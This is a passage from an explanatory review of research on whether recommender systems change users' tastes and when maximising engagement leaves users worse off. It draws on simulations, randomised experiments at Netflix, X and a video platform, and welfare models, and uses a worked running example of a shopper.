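Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. For one group, the platform cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth. These users saw fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test measured exposure and engagement, so we can't tell from it whether anyone's taste for the videos changed.

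### Models in which taste settles

Dean and Morgenstern assume biased assimilation, which means that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length one. Affinity, the person's liking for an item, is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each showing, the preference arrow p becomes

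p + η × (affinity) × q,

where q is the item's arrow and η is the person's sensitivity. The model then rescales the result to length one. Preferences can therefore change direction but can't grow without limit.

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, if the system keeps showing a person one item she likes even slightly, her preferences converge on it. With a starting affinity of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.1, affinity reaches 0.91 after 25 showings. They conclude that getting high ratings is almost trivial, because the system can pick anything the person doesn't dislike and repeat it. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the system found the right item in the first place. When there are fewer items than people, many individual tastes converge on the nearest available item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

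A recommender system can also try to leave a customer's preferences where they were. Recommending a random mix of items from different sides of her taste can keep her preferences nearly unchanged, whereas repeating the closest match slowly pulls her towards that item. The system must know her initial preferences and have a varied enough catalogue. The proof that this works also requires her sensitivity to recommendations to decline over time. If it stays constant, her preferences keep shifting a little with each item.

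*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a user whose preferences move slightly towards every item shown, whether or not the user likes it. These shifts get smaller over time. One parameter controls how strongly the system favours the items it expects the user to like most, and at zero the system picks items at random. Depending on the system's settings, the user's preferences have one possible end point or several.

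When the parameter is below a certain threshold, there is only one point where preferences and recommendations both stop changing, so a person's initial tastes don't affect where she ends up. At very high values there can be several such points, and her initial tastes help determine which one she reaches. In a simulation with three items, users with three different starting tastes all ended at the same point when the parameter was 7, but at different points when it was 8. The threshold that Lankireddy and colleagues prove for these items is only 1, so there can still be a single end point at values well above it.

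In this model, random recommendations draw everyone's preferences towards the average of the catalogue and erase whatever was distinctive about each person. Exploration prevents the system from settling on an early guess, but here it also moves people away from their original tastes. At every resting point, the system's estimate matches the user's preferences exactly, so a system could predict a customer's preferences perfectly even if it had completely changed them.

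Models of opinion change include influences besides recommendations. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), recommendations and other people both influence a user, but the user's own fixed prejudice limits how far their opinion moves, much like the pull b in Ines's case. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) drops the usual assumption that users are passive and lets them accept a loss in the content they consume in return for less drift.

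*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) finds in simulations that many content stances do not change users' opinions, and that some initial distributions of opinion polarise more easily than others. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* simulates 100 people receiving recommendations over 30 time steps. Occasionally showing people content that differs from their opinions weakens the drift towards extremes, but the platform has to balance this against engagement.

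### Why the models disagree

Curmei and colleagues give the clearest comparison because they test the same recommenders, including a greedy one, on simulated people who respond in different ways.

When preferences change through mere exposure, each showing of an item moves a customer's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards it. The greedy recommender repeats one item, and her preferences converge on it. If a recommender adds some randomness, her preferences move around the catalogue instead. Her ratings stay fairly constant as this happens, so it would be hard to tell from them that her tastes were changing.

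In Curmei and colleagues' version of conditioning, a customer's preferences move towards items that are better than she expected and away from items that are worse. The greedy recommender first finds something she likes, and she grows more enthusiastic about it. Once her expectations catch up, a small disappointment starts a decline, and she loses interest until a different item surprises her and the cycle repeats. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, and they suggest that their formula may be at fault.

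Under pure hedonic adaptation, a person's preferences return to their baseline whatever the recommender does. When the researchers combine adaptation with mere exposure, her preferences still shift, but they stay closer to the baseline than under mere exposure alone.

The same recommender can lead to lasting change, endless cycles or a return to the baseline. The assumed human response determines which outcomes are possible, though the system's settings also affect the outcome. Curmei and colleagues didn't test their models against data from a working recommender, and they say such models need testing before anyone uses them to describe real customers.

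The psychological experiments can't yet settle the matter. Hekkert and colleagues found a gain of 0.2 points per showing, about 3% of the range of a seven-point scale, while ratings of the paintings fell by about 4% of their scale per viewing. But the experiments differed in their participants, what they looked at and for how long, so subtracting one effect from the other would not give a meaningful estimate of a − b for a shop or a video feed.

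A useful estimate would require measuring both forces in the same people, using the kinds of item that the service recommends. The measurements would have to continue for months, because satiation can appear within a minute while a habit may take half a year to form. The rows of Ines's table differ so little after one round that a short experiment with noisy ratings could easily miss a change that would eventually change her tastes a lot.

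## What do experiments on real customers show?

A company can randomly assign customers to one of two versions of its system. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. The difference may be in exposure (what customers were shown), behaviour (what they clicked, bought or watched) or taste (what they like). Most experiments measure exposure and behaviour because companies log them anyway.

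Suppose the shop raises the number of baking items on Ines's page from 10 in every hundred to 20, and she clicks on one in five of them both before and after. Her baking clicks double, from two to four, though her taste is exactly what it was. In general,

clicks on a category = items shown × clicks per item shown.

A rise in clicks per item shown is better evidence of a new taste, but the system may have found products that better suit customers' existing tastes. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure tastes separately from the recommendations, for instance by surveying people away from the service or by offering both experimental groups the same options.

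### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers of a large Chinese video platform to go to bed. The platform, which has more than 400 million daily users, wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night viewing. It promoted the videos to a random tenth of its users for eight days. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

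Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to the ranking score of every reminder video for these users. The boost made a reminder more likely, but not certain, to appear in the feed, and it stopped once a user had received one. Everybody else got the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest, all active on the first day.

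Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, was the same in both groups. The difference in late-night use shrank after the campaign but was still there two months later, as these weekly estimates show:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
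| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The late-night figures are statistically solid in every week. The figures for total use after the campaign week are much less certain, because each is at most about twice its standard error.

The boost may have reduced late-night use in one group, as the platform had hoped. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower with the boost than without it, but chance could easily explain so small a difference.

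The experiment measured exposure (the mix of videos in people's feeds) and behaviour (time spent and videos played). It didn't measure taste, and nobody asked viewers whether they were sleeping worse or wished they had stopped watching.

### Could one video do that?

About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the boost affected only users who received a reminder because of it, the whole increase must come from about 16 in 100 users. Luo and colleagues divide the average increase by that share and estimate that a reminder raised these users' late-night use by 93%.

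That percentage exaggerates the effect because it compares the extra viewing with average late-night use across everyone, including the third or so of the sample who never opened the app at those hours during the campaign. The people who received a boosted reminder were by definition watching late at night. If they normally watched three times as much at night as the average user, the same extra viewing would be an increase of about 31%. This is still a lot for one video of under thirty seconds on a service that shows a typical user about 400 videos a day.

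Luo and colleagues think the reminder worked as forced exploration. In their account, the system had underestimated some viewers' interest in celebrities and lacked the evidence to correct its estimate, like the shop that stopped showing Ines baking equipment. The reminder supplied that evidence, and the system changed its recommendations.

Their model adds a reason why ordinary use wouldn't correct the mistake. Let θ be a viewer's taste for celebrity videos and m the system's estimate of it, both between 0 and 1. New data move the estimate by

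ω × (θ − m),

where ω is the weight that the system gives to the data. Because updates are costly, the system changes its recommendations only if the move exceeds some threshold. Say θ is 0.6, m is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Routine data with a weight of 0.1 would move the estimate by 0.04, and nothing would happen. Data from the reminder with a weight of 0.5 would move it by 0.2, and the recommendations would change.

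θ is a constant in this model. The idea that the system changed and the viewer didn't is therefore an assumption of the theory, and support for it has to come from the data.

For eight weeks after the boost ended, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the other group's and the share of anime 2.5% higher, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The gains tended to be larger in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. People in the boosted group also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category, whether or not it had much to do with celebrities. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had only advertised celebrities, this increase would also have been larger in the categories linked to celebrity videos. They attribute it to the system choosing better videos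 within each category.

Researchers can't tell from a changed feed alone whether the viewer's tastes or the system's recommendations changed first. If she had come to like gaming videos first, she would have watched more of them and the system would have shown her more.

The changes in the feed are also tiny. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03% of recommendations, and in the campaign week its share rose by 1.46% of that, or 0.03 percentage points. Even if the whole rise occurred among the 16 users in 100 whom the boost reached, their share went from about 2.0% to 2.2%, which is one extra celebrity video in every 550 or so. That seems unlikely to keep anyone up. Gaming videos gained more, but perhaps people tend to watch gaming videos at three in the morning, in which case staying up later changed what the feed showed them. The explanation could still be right if the feed chose better videos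 within each category, because that wouldn't change these shares. But then Luo and colleagues could not directly observe the most important part of the explanation.

Two of the statistical tests are weaker than they look. The theory predicts the largest changes for viewers who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates do peak there, but the differences between groups of viewers are within the range of chance. The daily analyses also appear to count several days from one person as independent observations, which makes small changes in the feed seem more certain than they are. (The weekly estimates of late-night use avoid this problem.)

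Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in the viewers, who may have felt more attached to the platform after a favourite actor spoke to them kindly. They argue that more attached viewers would also have watched more live broadcasts, and these viewers didn't. But someone could grow fonder of the video feed without becoming interested in live broadcasts.

A further experiment could show whether late-night use stayed high because of the system or because the viewers had changed. The platform could show reminders to two groups but exclude one group's responses from the training data. If use stayed high only in the group whose responses were included, the system's learning would be the cause, but if it stayed high in both, the viewers would have changed. Without such a test, the evidence is strong that a brief boost raised use for weeks, but only suggestive about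 why.

### Two months of updates at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues analyse a holdback test that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group got every improvement that engineers released during the test, such as new model designs and new weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings.

The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%, which is about two extra minutes a week for someone who watches ten hours. The number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%.

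Aridor and colleagues measured how concentrated viewing was across all subscribers using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of every title. The index is 0.5 if two titles each get half the plays, and 0.25 if four titles each get a quarter. The updates reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mainly to titles that ranked below them but still in the top half. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because those titles generate too little data for even a good system to find their audience.

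These results differ from the loss of collective diversity in the simulated shop, but they don't refute it, because both groups of subscribers had a recommender throughout. The test compares a newer recommender with an older one, so it can show that better algorithms spread viewing more widely, but not how months of feedback change viewing under either recommender.

It is less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. Subscribers watched at least half an hour (or the full running time, if shorter) of 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but both measures fell slightly as a proportion of all the titles they started. Better recommendations may have led people to try a few extra titles that they enjoyed a little less than their usual choices. Aridor and colleagues tested this explanation, but the data were compatible with the extra titles being either better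 or worse matches.

Netflix's holdback test measured exposure and behaviour. If Netflix shows a subscriber more films of moderate popularity, she may watch more of them without any change in taste. Thumbs-up ratings are stated preferences, but they can't show whether preferences shifted here because the two groups rated different titles.

All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, so employees chose which outcomes to analyse, but that isn't a reason to dismiss a randomised test on 8.5 million people. Netflix had also tested each update separately for improvements, so a gain from the whole bundle was likely from the start.

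### What if Netflix stopped personalising?

A company is unlikely to switch off its recommender for months to measure what it is worth, so Zielnicki and colleagues estimate this with their model of viewing choices. In the model, a title's value to a customer depends on what she has watched before, and a recommendation adds to that value.

They estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, compared with 12% if it used a popularity list. A popularity list therefore provides only about a quarter of the engagement that the full system adds over random recommendations. It would also greatly reduce the diversity of viewing, while random recommendations would barely increase it.

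Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a real experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less. Predicted and actual switching between titles had a correlation of 0.86, which is good support for the model's account of small changes in prominence. The experiment did not test replacing the entire recommender, which is a far bigger change.

In the holdback test, the number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to ten years of better algorithms.

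Their model allows a customer's predicted tastes to change as she watches. But someone who watches three Korean dramas in a row may have become a fan or may always have been one, and economists have long struggled to tell which. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these explanations. A model can therefore predict very well what people will watch next without showing whether watching changed their tastes.

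In a podcast experiment at Spotify, personalisation increased listening but narrowed what each person listened to. Updates to Netflix's personalised system increased both viewing hours and the number of titles each person played. However, the Netflix test compared two personalised systems, while the Spotify test did not. The number of distinct titles people play also tends to rise when they watch more, even if they divide their time unevenly among those titles. Both experiments measured what people played, not what they would have chosen from a neutral list.

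### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some experiments ask people how much they like things. Adomavicius and colleagues found that for each star researchers added to or subtracted from a displayed prediction, people's own ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people gave their ratings straight after watching or listening.

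The effect also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ines would give a film three stars on her own, but the system shows her a prediction of four. If she then gives it 3.35, the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of one.

With this effect alone, the mistake would shrink each time the system retrains. If the system displayed 3.35 for a very similar film, she would rate that film about 3.12 and the next about 3.04, because each round keeps only 35% of the previous error. For the error to grow, people's ratings would have to move by more than one star for each star of error, or something else, such as growing familiarity, would have to push them up.

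People might move their ratings towards a displayed prediction out of politeness or carelessness. So in one set of experiments, participants bought songs at prices they named themselves. An extra star in the displayed prediction raised the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Because they were spending money, the effect is harder to dismiss as careless reporting. But they might still have treated the prediction as a hint about quality and paid more without enjoying the song more.

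In the result most relevant to a customer like Ines, researchers told people that certain items were their top recommendations but displayed no ratings, and found no discernible effect on how people later rated the items. The influence seems to come from the displayed number, and many home pages and video feeds show no predicted rating. But many shops display the average rating from other customers, which had about as much influence as a personalised prediction in an experiment with jokes. Displaying both had no more influence than displaying one.

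Companies can weaken the effect by changing how they display predictions, but they have not found a way to remove it. Researchers tested seven designs, and all left some bias. Graphics caused less bias than numbers when people answered on a numerical scale.

These experiments varied the predictions at random, so they give strong evidence that seeing a prediction affects the preferences people state. Most measured those preferences soon after people saw the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month, so it is not yet known whether the predictions change people's actual preferences or only the ones they report.

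### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

One advantage of studying political opinions is that surveys can measure them without reference to a feed. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments.

In three of the experiments, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and about a week later came back to watch videos on the same issue. After each video they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, three did, to imitate a filter bubble, a feed that mostly repeats the side a person has been watching. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes, and then answered the questions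 again.

With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos that people chose was 12 percentage points lower among conservatives and 6 points higher among liberals than with balanced recommendations. Liu and colleagues calculate that people who clicked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted system offered them more videos from one side. The figures are therefore not enough to show that people were seeking out videos from their own side. The same limit applies to Ines's doubled baking clicks.

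Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. Most differences in opinion between people shown slanted recommendations and people shown balanced ones were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

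A result close to zero is informative only if the experiment could have detected a larger effect. Liu and colleagues estimate that theirs could reliably detect shifts of between 0.02 and 0.04. They also randomly assigned moderates their first video. Among those who then received slanted recommendations, people who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than people who started with a liberal one, so the survey could detect persuasion when it occurred.

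The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which videos become increasingly extreme. People watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The type of sequence made no detectable difference to their opinions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also responded only to the last video, not a person's full history, so the experiments tested slanted recommendations more than personalised ones. The time limit matters most, because in the simple model of Ines's tastes, one round of recommendations shifted them by less than a percentage point even when she eventually lost all interest in camping.

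### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with people using their own accounts. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

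Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative. The shift in opinions was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 41% of those who switched had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no detectable change in which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

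Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. This is probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists and they kept following those accounts afterwards, so the chronological feed still showed them the activists' posts.

This may explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. An experiment that only removes the algorithm will miss any influence that outlasts it, so the result doesn't rule out that feed algorithms influence opinion, though many people read it as evidence that they don't. Similarly, if Ines kept her taste for tents after the shop stopped recommending them, the recommendations could still have helped create it.

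Of these experiments, the one on X comes closest to demonstrating a preference shift, because it lasted for weeks and measured opinions separately from behaviour. But it does not establish that a feedback loop can change a customer's tastes. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations, so people's opinions may have shifted because of what the platform favoured overall, rather than because the system kept adapting to each person. Tastes, such as a preference for camping over baking, may also form differently from views about a foreign president, which a few persuasive posts can change.

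### Where simulation still stands in for experiment

For products, films and music, most claims that a feedback loop changes people's tastes rest on simulation. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), for example, simulates readers of 40,000 news articles to examine how repeated recommendations change what they read and prefer. Its conclusions, like those of the models of changing taste, depend on real people responding as the program assumes.

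*SimUSER* (2025) uses a better measure of taste than most experiments on real people, but its subjects were 50 simulated users, each played by a language model. The recommender offered them only action and horror films. At several points, the researchers asked them to rate 500 films drawn at random, independently of the recommender. Ratings for action and horror rose, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and ratings for very different genres tended to fall. These results can't show that real people's tastes would change in the same way, because the language models were trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, possibly including the idea that familiarity breeds liking. The paper calls for further validation.

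Randomised experiments support four other claims: recommendations change what people see and consume, small changes to a ranking can alter use for weeks, people's ratings move towards the predicted ratings they are shown, and a feed algorithm can shift some political opinions. None of the experiments isolates the effect of retraining, so the claim that each round of the feedback loop narrows consumption a little more also depends on simulation.

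The missing experiment would randomly assign a shop's customers to receive either recommendations that adapt to their clicks or recommendations that ignore them. After six months or a year, the shop would offer everyone the same choice, say between an unfamiliar tent and an unfamiliar bread tin, on a page that no algorithm had arranged. If 60% of one group chose the bread tin, the shop would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points at the usual level of significance, and about 37,000 in each to detect a difference of one point. The Netflix holdback test was more than a hundred times larger than that, so big companies already have enough customers to run the experiment. They would have to keep customers in their assigned groups for much longer than 60 days.

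## When does more engagement leave customers worse off?

Even perfect predictions can leave a customer worse off if the company has chosen the wrong outcome to maximise. Engagement is a common choice, partly because it gives the system something definite to rank by, such as how long it expects each person to watch a post. The general aim of keeping people entertained is too vague to determine which post to show to whom, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out.

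Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, presents extra viewing time as a success. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes its finance chief, Susan Li, who told investors in October 2026 that "our relevance launches in Q3 increased Reels time spent by over 4%". Reels are Instagram's short videos, and the launches were changes to the system that ranks them. A year earlier, Meta (2025) had told investors that better and more relevant content from its recommenders had led to 5% more time on Facebook.

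Better videos may well explain the extra time. But in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). We can't tell from the settlement or the viewing figure whether the extra 4% left people better off.

### How a good proxy goes bad

Goodhart's law is the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The law applies to any proxy that a system optimises hard enough.

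Suppose Ines's shop adds a feed of short videos, and three of them explain how to pitch a tent. The figures are invented:

| Video | Minutes Ines watches | Value to her, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Clear instructions | 3 | 6 |
| Clear instructions, padded, with the crucial step at the end | 7 | 4 |

If the system replaces the muddled video with the clear one, she watches for longer and gets more value. If it then switches to the padded video, her viewing time more than doubles, but the value she gets falls by a third.

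An engineer who checked the proxy could still miss this problem, because longer viewing goes with greater value across the three videos (the correlation is 0.43). But the system picks only the video with the most minutes, and that video's extra minutes come from padding. As the catalogue grows and predictions improve, the system gets better at finding such videos.

Engagement still has two advantages as a proxy. It produces orders of magnitude more data than satisfaction surveys, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. It is also hard to fake, since anyone can claim to love documentaries but watching one takes up an evening. Neither advantage solves the problem with the padded video. Ines really did spend seven minutes watching it, and more data would help the shop estimate her viewing time more precisely without showing how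 valuable that time was to her.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host, who only wants to please, refills it. The guest may have wanted more or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The platform in their model is equally well-meaning, so its mistakes don't come from greed.

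The model divides each customer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Ines is watching the shop's videos. After each one, there is a probability p that her impulsive self wants another, in which case she carries on automatically. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay.

A customer's reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until she has had enough. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Each video takes time she would otherwise spend on something worth W to her. Her reflective self decides whether to open the feed, taking into account how she tends to behave once she is there.

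On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos, and each leaves her better off by v − W. After that, her impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. For a visit, this means that

expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the feed, and both quantities are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

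Let W be 1, so that the unit of welfare is the value of the time one video takes. With v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0, Ines watches five videos per visit and her welfare is 2/0.2 = 10. The shop then changes its videos, and she starts watching ten. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- The videos get better, so that v rises to 3.1 and q to 0.9. Her welfare rises from 10 to 21.
- The videos get more moreish, so that p rises from 0 to 5/6 and nothing else changes. Her welfare falls from 10 to 5.

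The length of her visits is the same in both cases, so the shop can't use it to tell them apart.

Videos that appeal to impulse are often more enjoyable on reflection too. The right-hand column of this table shows what happens if v rises along with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p:

| Moreishness p | Videos per visit, if she visits | Welfare if v stays at 3 | Welfare if v = 3 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
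| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.92 | 16.5 | She quits | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | She quits | She quits |

In the right-hand column, engagement and welfare rise together until p is about 0.55. After that, her visits keep getting longer but her welfare falls.

The table also shows why a heavy user might suddenly delete her account. If v stays at 3, Ines watches 14 videos per visit when p is 0.9, nearly three times as many as at the start. A small further increase in p makes visiting a net loss, and she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both columns the level of p that maximises engagement leaves her with a welfare of exactly zero, meaning the feed is worth no more to her than whatever else she could be doing.

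A company that looks only at totals may not notice such departures. If 5% of customers quit and the rest watch 10% more, total viewing still rises by 4.5%. Return visits are better evidence of what customers want on reflection than the length of a visit, although retention is also an imperfect proxy.

More engagement can also leave customers worse off when self-control isn't a problem. Suppose the shop spreads its advice on tents over a long series, so that Ines needs more videos to learn what she came for but gets less from each. With v = 1.4, q = 0.95 and p = 0, she watches 20 videos instead of five, and her welfare falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if maximising engagement lowers a customer's welfare, the content it selects must either be more moreish than the best content for her, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

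They also prove that maximising engagement brings customers close to the highest welfare available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has before it can trust engagement as a proxy for welfare.

In this model, the platform never leaves a customer worse off than if it didn't exist, because her reflective self foresees the wasted time and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. But real people misjudge themselves. If Ines thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95, she expects to gain 9 from each visit but loses 9.

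Later work has taken up the idea of temptation. The *Recommendation and Temptation* model, for example, separates what attracts users from what enriches them. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study recommendations for outings, where the customer has to spend time and travel before she knows whether she will enjoy herself. In one version of their proposal, the system recommends an outing only if the probability that it will be worth the time and travel is above some threshold.

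Suppose a restaurant across town would give Ines either £20 or £5 worth of enjoyment, with equal probability, and getting there costs her £10. The trip has a 50% chance of being worth it, so a system that requires a 70% chance would not recommend it. But the average gain is £2.50, so this rule protects customers from disappointment while also excluding some trips that are worthwhile on average. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers, so it is unclear whether a real system could estimate benefits and costs well enough to apply them.

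### What people say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

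Users rated tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

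These results give defenders of engagement some support. Ratings fell for politics but rose overall, so the ranking probably found tweets on other subjects that suited people better. However, the overall rise was tiny. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, but extra time is weak evidence of extra value if ratings barely move. The updates at Netflix similarly raised viewing without clearly improving how well each title suited subscribers.

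The audit covered a single moment for each person, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents. Giving people what they say they want may therefore shield them from disagreement. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might avoid this by finding civil ones from the other side, which were perhaps scarce among the 20 or so that each person rated.

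More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a language model to label the posts according to 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

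X's algorithm tended to favour posts that expressed values people ranked lower. The average correlation with people's rankings was 0.30 for the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts. For the promoted values, the correlation was −0.23 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans, and a second study by the same team found −0.20 and 0.04. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans.

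People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if every other action were a like.

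Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement come from just 149 people. A post that doesn't match a user's values also doesn't necessarily leave them worse off, since someone who ranks caring above tradition might still enjoy a post about a village festival.

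### Time that people would rather not spend

Ratings of individual posts can't show whether somebody spends too long on a feed. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment designed to measure this in about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody had to set limits, but 89% of the group did, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were happy with all of their use.

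The researchers also offered some participants, again chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess use was less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

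The estimated cost of this excess is surprisingly low, at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Forty-eight minutes a day is nearly 17 hours over that time, so each excess hour costs about 28 cents. The cost is presumably low because many of the excess minutes are almost worth having, so someone who means to stop at nine o'clock but stops at ten past loses little.

The cost across all American users is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse social media and still gain from it. This would be true of Ines if she wanted five of her videos and watched another 2.5 on impulse. A third of her viewing would be excess, but her welfare would be 7.5, compared with 10 if she had perfect self-control and zero if she watched nothing.

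The effects on well-being were also modest. Paying people to cut back raised their overall score by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

The experiment changed how long people used the apps, but not how the apps ranked posts. So it can't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from systems that maximise engagement, since people also overuse things that nobody personalises. It took place before short video became so widespread, and the researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. They also guided participants through setting limits, which probably led more of them to do it.

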